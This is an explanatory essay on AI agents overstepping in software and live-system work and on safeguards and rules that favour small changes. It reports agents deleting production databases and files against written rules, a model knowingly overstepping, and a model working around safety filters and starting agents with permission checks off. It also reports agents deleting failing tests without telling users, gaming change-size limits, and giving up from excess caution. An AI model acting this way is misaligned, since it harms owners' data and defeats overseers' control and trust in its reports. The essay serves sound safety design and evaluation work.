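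These results come from three models, two of them small, so leading models may do better. The researchers also designed many of the instructions to be unclear, and the percentages are not estimates of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

### What the AI companies' system cards report

The most specific figure on destructive actions comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic tested the model on a simulated production system. Each scenario began partway through a task that was hard to finish without side effects, with little time left and nobody available to ask. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3 percent of cases. In another 0.5 percent, it gave up without properly looking for a safe solution. This also counted as a failure, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

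Another test used real coding sessions at Anthropic in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut each record off just before the destructive action and had models choose what to do next. They chose a destructive action less than half the time, and Mythos Preview did so less often than Claude Opus 4.6. This rate is not comparable with the earlier 0.3 percent, because the second test included only sessions in which a model had originally acted destructively.

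Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that analyses of its internal workings indicate it was aware that it was overstepping. If so, clearer information about what an action will affect would not prevent all such actions. The three deletions above look more like cases where the agent didn't know what its command would do.

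Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) mentions improvements in obeying explicit constraints. The company's internal monitoring still caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with those checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, which could still mean dozens of cases per million responses.

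OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model must finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and the same on avoiding them while completing the task. OpenAI had added cautious instructions to the prompt for earlier models, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without them. In other tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The mix-up that erased home directories happened despite the good score for protecting a user's edits.

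OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the reduction in deletions could be larger or smaller.

### Making the small action the easy one

A safeguard protects little if an agent can reach the same data another way. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the delay to that route.

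Railway's dashboard also offers a preview. It collects proposed changes and shows the user what will be different before any of them takes effect. Other common limits restrict an agent's permissions, cap the number of items it can change in one step, or require a person's approval. They would not all have helped in the same incidents:

| Limit | PocketOS database | 48,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Useful if it named the production service | Would have listed thousands of files outside the test environment |
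| Delayed deletion | 48 hours to undo the mistake | Useful if the agent could not also delete the saved copies |
| Narrow permissions | A token for staging alone could not delete production data | An agent confined to the test files could not touch the live ones |
| Cap on items per step | No help, because the agent deleted one volume | Would have stopped the deletion early |
| Human approval | Depends on whether the request showed what the volume was for | Depends on whether the request showed where the links led |

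With a cap of 100 files per step, the agent would have needed 480 steps to delete all 48,000, leaving more time for somebody to notice. But a cap that only counts items would let an agent delete a database in one step while blocking the deletion of 101 temporary files, so the cap also has to account for what the items are.

Staged rollout works for a new release or a replaced server, but an agent cannot learn much by deleting 1 percent of a database, so deletions need a delay or a separate copy.

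Human approval is only useful if people read the requests. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of requests. Most may well be harmless, but someone who has approved dozens in a row may not look closely at the next. Asking for approval only before irreversible steps would make those requests stand out. Crane adds that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself and suggests, for example, sending it by text message.

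The software around a model can also make it easier for the model to ask clarifying questions. The same small OpenAI model asked one in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness, Codex, but in 10.5 percent of runs in an open-source harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex explicitly gives the model the option to ask.

The team that runs the service behind Kiro, the Amazon tool at the centre of the disputed outage in December 2025, uses an agent that mainly investigates. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read information. Its credentials for the company's AWS accounts are read-only. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis, supporting evidence and a recommended next step in less than 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer then decided what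 to do.

The read-only credentials protect the system more than the high percentage of read-only calls does. An investigation with 200 tool calls would still include about six that did more than read, and at PocketOS a single call was enough to cause the damage. The arrangement also covers only diagnosis, which is easier to make safe than repair. Somebody still has to carry out the repair, and an agent that does so needs permission to change the system.

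### What a learned preference would add

Permission limits work regardless of the agent's habits. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a volume, even if training has given it a strong preference for rebuilding. But limits only remove options, and the agent still has to choose among the rest. If it may restart any of 12 services and one is faulty, permissions can't restrict it to that one unless somebody already knows where the fault is.

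A learned preference would matter most within those limits. It could lead an agent to try the narrower of two permitted repairs and to stop once the repair works, which many agents in Incident-Arena did not do. It could also help where nobody thought to set a limit, as with the links into the live files. An agent that proposed fewer drastic actions would also send people fewer approval requests, so they could give each one more attention.

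Relying on the preference alone would be risky. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules against destructive commands that nobody had requested. Training may work better than written rules, but the results for Mythos 5 suggest it does not eliminate the behaviour.

Training and limits prevent more needless deletions together than either does alone. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 risky tasks and attempts a needless deletion in 3 percent of them, or 300. If limits block 99 percent of those attempts, three succeed. If training also cuts the attempt rate to 0.3 percent, the agent makes 30 attempts, and the expected number of successful deletions falls to 0.3.

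This calculation assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that the limits stop the attempts remaining after training as reliably as they stop the others. Training would probably remove the obvious mistakes first. The remaining deletions would tend to look harmless, and a person reading a preview could easily miss the danger too.

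## Writing the rule so that the agent stays useful

An agent that prefers small changes too strongly will keep adjusting single settings when only a rebuild would restore the service. How its designers write the preference down affects how often this happens. They could use:

- a weighted penalty, which subtracts points for impact from the points for a successful repair
- a strict order, which asks first whether a repair is sufficient and compares sizes only among sufficient repairs
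- a fixed budget, which caps how much the agent may change
- a budget with exceptions, which the agent may exceed after explaining why and getting approval

### A penalty applied to two faults

In the earlier example of a failed service, the agent could wait (A), correct one configuration value (B), roll back the last release (C), or delete and recreate the environment (D). A penalty rule could score each option like this:

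score = 100 × chance of repair − λ × components touched

When the fault is in a single component, B works 90 percent of the time and touches one component, so it scores 90 − λ. D works 97 percent of the time and touches 40, so it scores 97 − 40λ. B scores higher when 39λ exceeds 7, which means λ is above about 0.18.

Now suppose the environment really is corrupt, so that B and C each work only 10 percent of the time, while D still works 97 percent of the time. Recreating the environment is then the right choice, but an agent following the rule will choose it only if 97 − 40λ is greater than 10 − λ, which requires λ to be below about 2.2.

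| Option | Local fault, λ = 1 | Local fault, λ = 5 | Corrupt environment, λ = 1 | Corrupt environment, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Correct one value | **89** | **85** | 9 | **5** |
| C. Roll back | 68 | 20 | −2 | −50 |
| D. Recreate | 57 | −103 | **57** | −103 |

With λ at 1, the agent chooses correctly both times. With λ at 5, it tries to correct a value in the corrupt environment, a fix that fails nine times out of ten. When the fix fails, every remaining repair has a negative score, so the agent stops and the service stays down.

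The workable range for λ, 0.18 to 2.2, depends on the size of the system. If recreating the environment touched 400 components, the range would be about 0.02 to 0.22, and a λ of 1 would rule out a rebuild that the owner wanted. Using the share of components affected instead of the number would mostly solve this, but the rule would then treat wiping out a small service and a large one as equally serious.

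Training can be just as sensitive to the weight. In a simulated control task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), agents trained with a fixed penalty weight of 1 massively violated the task's constraint, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. The paper's own method adjusted the weight automatically, so it didn't have to be guessed.

The agent also has to work out which fault it is facing, and the weight λ sets how much evidence it needs before it does something drastic. With λ at 1, the rule recreates the environment once the agent thinks corruption is more than 40 percent likely, and raising λ to 2 moves that threshold to 89 percent.

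### Orders, budgets and exceptions

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a strict order in which an agent maximises its first reward and uses the second only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. If the first reward is the chance of repair, the agent recreates the environment for both faults, because 97 percent is more than 90. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that under such an order, even an infinitesimal gain on the first goal outweighs a large gain on the second.

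A threshold prevents this. If a repair counts as sufficient when it has at least an 85 percent chance of working, B is the smallest sufficient repair for the local fault and D is the only one for the corrupt environment. On a harder fault, though, there might be no option that reaches 85 percent. Accepting any repair whose chance of working is within ten percentage points of the best option's gives the same two choices here and always leaves the agent at least one repair to try. It can be hard to train agents to follow such rules. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods had no theoretical guarantees and that agents sometimes could not reach the goal.

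The order is easier to apply to code because tests usually show whether a fix works. An agent can write several patches and submit the smallest one that passes. On a live system, a fix must also preserve stored data to count as "sufficient". Otherwise, an agent could follow the order and still choose a rebuild that loses data.

No fixed budget handles both faults correctly if the agent picks the repair most likely to work within that budget. With a budget of one to 39 components, the agent cannot recreate the corrupt environment, and with 40 or more, it recreates the environment for the local fault too. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight implies a set of constraints, but the implied limit varies with the problem. In this example, a λ of 1 works like a budget of one component for the local fault and 40 for the corrupt environment.

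A budget does have one advantage over a penalty or a threshold: it still holds when the agent's estimates are wrong. If the agent mistakes a healthy environment for a corrupt one, the other two rules let it recreate the environment, but a budget of five components does not.

Exceptions let an agent make large repairs without losing the rule's protection. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) considers what should happen when the right change lies outside the files an agent is permitted to edit. The rule could forbid the agent from editing other files, have it ask a person or another agent to extend its permissions, or let it extend them itself and record why. A recorded reason may be enough for a patch, but irreversible actions need approval beforehand.

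| Rule | Local fault | Corrupt environment |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 1 | Correct one value | Recreate |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | Correct one value | Correct one value |
| Strict order on the chance of repair | Recreate | Recreate |
| Smallest option with at least an 85% chance | Correct one value | Recreate |
| Budget of five components | Correct one value | Correct one value |
| Budget of five components, with exceptions | Correct one value | Ask to recreate |

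Asking for an exception takes time, and if nobody answers at night, the rule becomes a fixed budget. The agent also has to recognise when to ask. In one part of their benchmark, Chen and colleagues gave agents tasks with a lasting obstacle and no tool for asking for help. The agents gathered enough evidence of the obstacle in 98.6 percent of runs, yet in a third of runs they continued until they had used all 80 permitted steps.

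An approval also has to cover exactly what the agent then does. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a classification of six ways an agent's software can execute something other than what a person approved. The workflow it studies compares the files after every block of tasks and requires work to stop if any undeclared file has changed. Such limits are still rare. In a survey of 10,008 repositories that the paper also cites, fewer than 1 percent of agent configuration files declared any permission boundaries.

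The forms can be combined. On a live system, an agent could choose the smallest repair that is likely enough to work, carry it out if it fits the budget, and ask before proceeding if it doesn't. The request should show that a smaller repair has failed or why it would fail, and that the conditions for safe replacement hold. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high impact penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. In training, a penalty is still convenient because reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise.

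### Small patches that leave the cause

A preference for small changes could encourage an agent to hide a symptom, since making a function return before it crashes may take only one line. But fixing the cause is often a small change too.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 12 tasks that no agent solved, although each developer's fix changed at most ten lines in one file. In ten of the 12, the best agents misjudged where to make the fix or how broad it should be, often by treating the symptom. One bug in a charting library doubled a figure's resolution every time a user saved and reloaded it on a high-resolution screen. The best agent edited four files to try to stop the doubling, while the developer's three-line fix restored the original value before saving.

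A preference for small edits would not have prevented that repair, but it would not have revealed the cause either. Agents seem to benefit more from better investigation. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), agents fixed more bugs when given a description of the chain of causes behind a failure, while median patch sizes differed by at most four lines. About half of the diagnoses the researchers inspected contained no cause near the fault, so the diagnoses did not simply point to it.

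Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks. This is a correlation across agents of very different ability, so waiting may not be the cause. Still, a rule can be strict about edits without limiting how much an agent reads or tests. For example, one prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* requires the agent to predict from its explanation which inputs will fail and which will pass, then check, before changing anything.

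The conflict is real when a fault occurs in several places. *OmniCode* (2026) lists partial fixes among agents' typical failures, for example when an agent corrects how a program writes one file format but not another. A tight budget would give the agent a reason to stop after the first format, especially if the tests covered only that one.

### Duplicated code

Copying code can look safer than reusing it. Suppose a shop has a function that calculates delivery dates, and an agent needs a slightly different version for gift orders. To reuse the function, the agent has to add an option and check the six places that already call it. A copy adds 15 lines and changes no existing code, so a rule that penalises wide-reaching changes favours the copy. If the calculation turns out to be wrong, somebody may correct one version and miss the other.

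Agents already duplicate code more than people do, at least in one project. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared each new function in 617 pull requests with the functions already in the repository. The average similarity score for the closest match was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. In a larger sample of projects, reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests showed less anger and disgust than their comments on people's, so reviewers may not notice the duplication. But the classifier used to detect emotion in the comments was trained on general English and may misread technical remarks.

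Evidence from larger datasets supports the same conclusion. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports an analysis by the companies GitClear and GitKraken of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication was 81 percent higher than in the period before AI tools, and the share of changes that moved existing code, a sign of reuse, was down 70 percent. Code that suppresses errors without examining their cause was up 47 percent. This evidence is harder to interpret because AI assisted only about a quarter of the commits, and other habits may have changed over the same years.

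*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared projects that adopted agents with those that did not. Among projects that had not used AI tools before, it estimated that adoption raised code complexity by 35 percent and warnings from automatic code checks by 18 percent. Duplicated lines rose by 8 percent, but this difference could be due to chance.

None of these studies tested a preference for small changes. Today's agents both over-edit and duplicate, so the preference cannot be the main cause of the duplication, though a badly written rule could make it worse.

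### Debt from many small patches

Each patch in a long series can be reasonable while the program as a whole becomes harder to change. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents build programs and then extend their own code through three to eight stages. One of their measures, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten separate paths through them. They calculate each function's complexity as:

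mass = number of paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion increased in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of 473 human-led projects. In one run, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines, partly because the agent handled seven settings with seven nearly identical pairs of branches. Meanwhile, the amount of code changed per stage fell from 97 percent of the program's length early on to 30 percent at the end. Part of that fall happened because the programs grew, but the results still show that relatively smaller changes do not guarantee a healthier program.

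A prompt that warned against wordy and over-engineered code lowered erosion from the start, but in most cases it did not stop the decline. Agents given the prompt also passed all the tests slightly less often.

Restructuring can prevent this kind of debt, but a rule that judges each patch separately will usually reject it. Suppose that reorganising the seven settings takes 200 changed lines and reduces each later change from 25 lines to five. After ten changes, the reorganisation has saved as many lines as it took, but the 25-line patch looks smaller at every step.

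It is less clear that agents avoid restructuring. Horikawa, Li and colleagues found in *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) that restructuring was an explicit aim of 26 percent of agents' commits to Java projects. These restructuring commits slightly reduced the size and complexity of classes, Java's main units of code, but did not consistently remove known signs of poor design. But in GitClear's data, changes to code untouched for a year fell by 74 percent between 2023 and 2026. Agents may be tidying recent code while old code goes untouched.

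Simply asking for more restructuring can also lead to large edits with little benefit. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, asked agents to refactor small, clean programs ten times in a row. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first round, but all five models kept editing. In the most extreme case, the changes added up to 31 times the length of the original code before the agent first stopped.

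A separate restructuring task needs its own budget, a stated purpose and a clear end point. If the agent says which future changes the task would make easier, the owner can decide whether those changes are likely enough to justify the work.

### Changes that are small only on paper

An agent trained to make small changes may also learn to make changes that only score as small. If the rule counts lines, the agent can squeeze a loop, two conditions and a calculation into one line. Counting tokens instead removes most of that advantage. Orlanski's erosion measure helps detect a related trick, where the agent packs new logic into an already complicated function instead of writing a clear new one.

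A second way is to move the effect into configuration. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example in which an agent fixes a bug in how a program reads dates and also sets a fixed time zone for the project's automated checks, which affects the whole team. If the date tests passed only with that setting, a necessity test would count it as needed, so only a measure of reach would show the problem. The agent also deletes two failing tests without telling the user, another small edit that makes a result look successful.

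Agents can also pass other checks by deleting code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had agents repair violations of coding rules with feedback from a checker. Since deleting the offending code also removes the violation, the researchers added a separate check for deletions. That check accounted for 13 to 42 percent of the extra cost of the feedback.

An agent could also stay within a limit of 50 lines per patch by submitting a 400-line rewrite in eight parts. Reviewers often want large work split up, so the rule should allow the split but count the total for the whole task. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss edits that the agent made and then reversed. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by adding up the lines changed in every round and dividing by the length of the original program. On a live system, the rule should likewise add up the effects of 40 commands that each delete one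 component.

### Tasks that expose both failures

A test of the whole rule needs tasks where the right amount of change varies:

| Right response | Example in code | Example on a live system | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A bug that a colleague has already fixed | A false alarm | Needless edits |
| Local change | An off-by-one error | One wrong configuration value | Over-editing and needless rebuilding |
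| Broad change | A new type of value that dozens of files must accept | A corrupt environment | Partial repairs and excessive caution |

The next table applies four fixed habits to the live examples, using the chances of repair given earlier. Success means only that the service works afterwards, and adjusting a healthy value is assumed to do no harm. The last column counts the components each habit changes unnecessarily across the three tasks.

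| Agent's habit | False alarm | Local fault | Corrupt environment | Extra components touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always corrects one value | 100% | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Always recreates the environment | 97% | 97% | 97% | 79 |
| Matches the repair to the fault | 100% | 90% | 97% | 0 |

The agent that always rebuilds has the highest average success, at 97 percent, and the agent that matches the repair to the fault has 96. Counting extra components reveals the rebuilding, but it gives the matching agent the same score as an agent that does nothing. The averages also depend on the mix of tasks. If 90 percent of the tasks were local faults and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, the agent that always corrects one value would average 87 percent and the matching agent 91, so the average would barely reveal the first agent's excessive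 caution. Results for the three kinds of task should therefore stay separate.

For code, Gloaguen and colleagues already provide part of such a set with their unfixed, partly fixed and fixed bugs. Examples of broad changes would have to come from elsewhere, such as accepted patches that updated every use of a shared function.

Each attempt then needs four scores:

- Success should cover existing behaviour and stored data as well as the reported fault. When no change is needed, it should also require the agent to say so.
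- Necessity should take account of behaviour that the tests miss. Goel and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report it next to the resolve rate. Added tests should have a separate count.
- Reach should include the components, data and users that a configuration change affects, even if the agent edited only one file.
- Reversibility should come from an actual attempt to undo the agent's work, recording how long it takes and what is still missing afterwards.

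If the rule allows exceptions, the evaluation should also record how often the agent asks for permission. The agent is right to ask before recreating a corrupt environment, but if it asks before every one-line repair, it saves its owner little work.

Some of the broad tasks should follow a series of small ones on the same code. An agent that has packed every earlier request into one growing function would then have to work with that function, and how well it does on the last task would show some of the harm its earlier patches had done.
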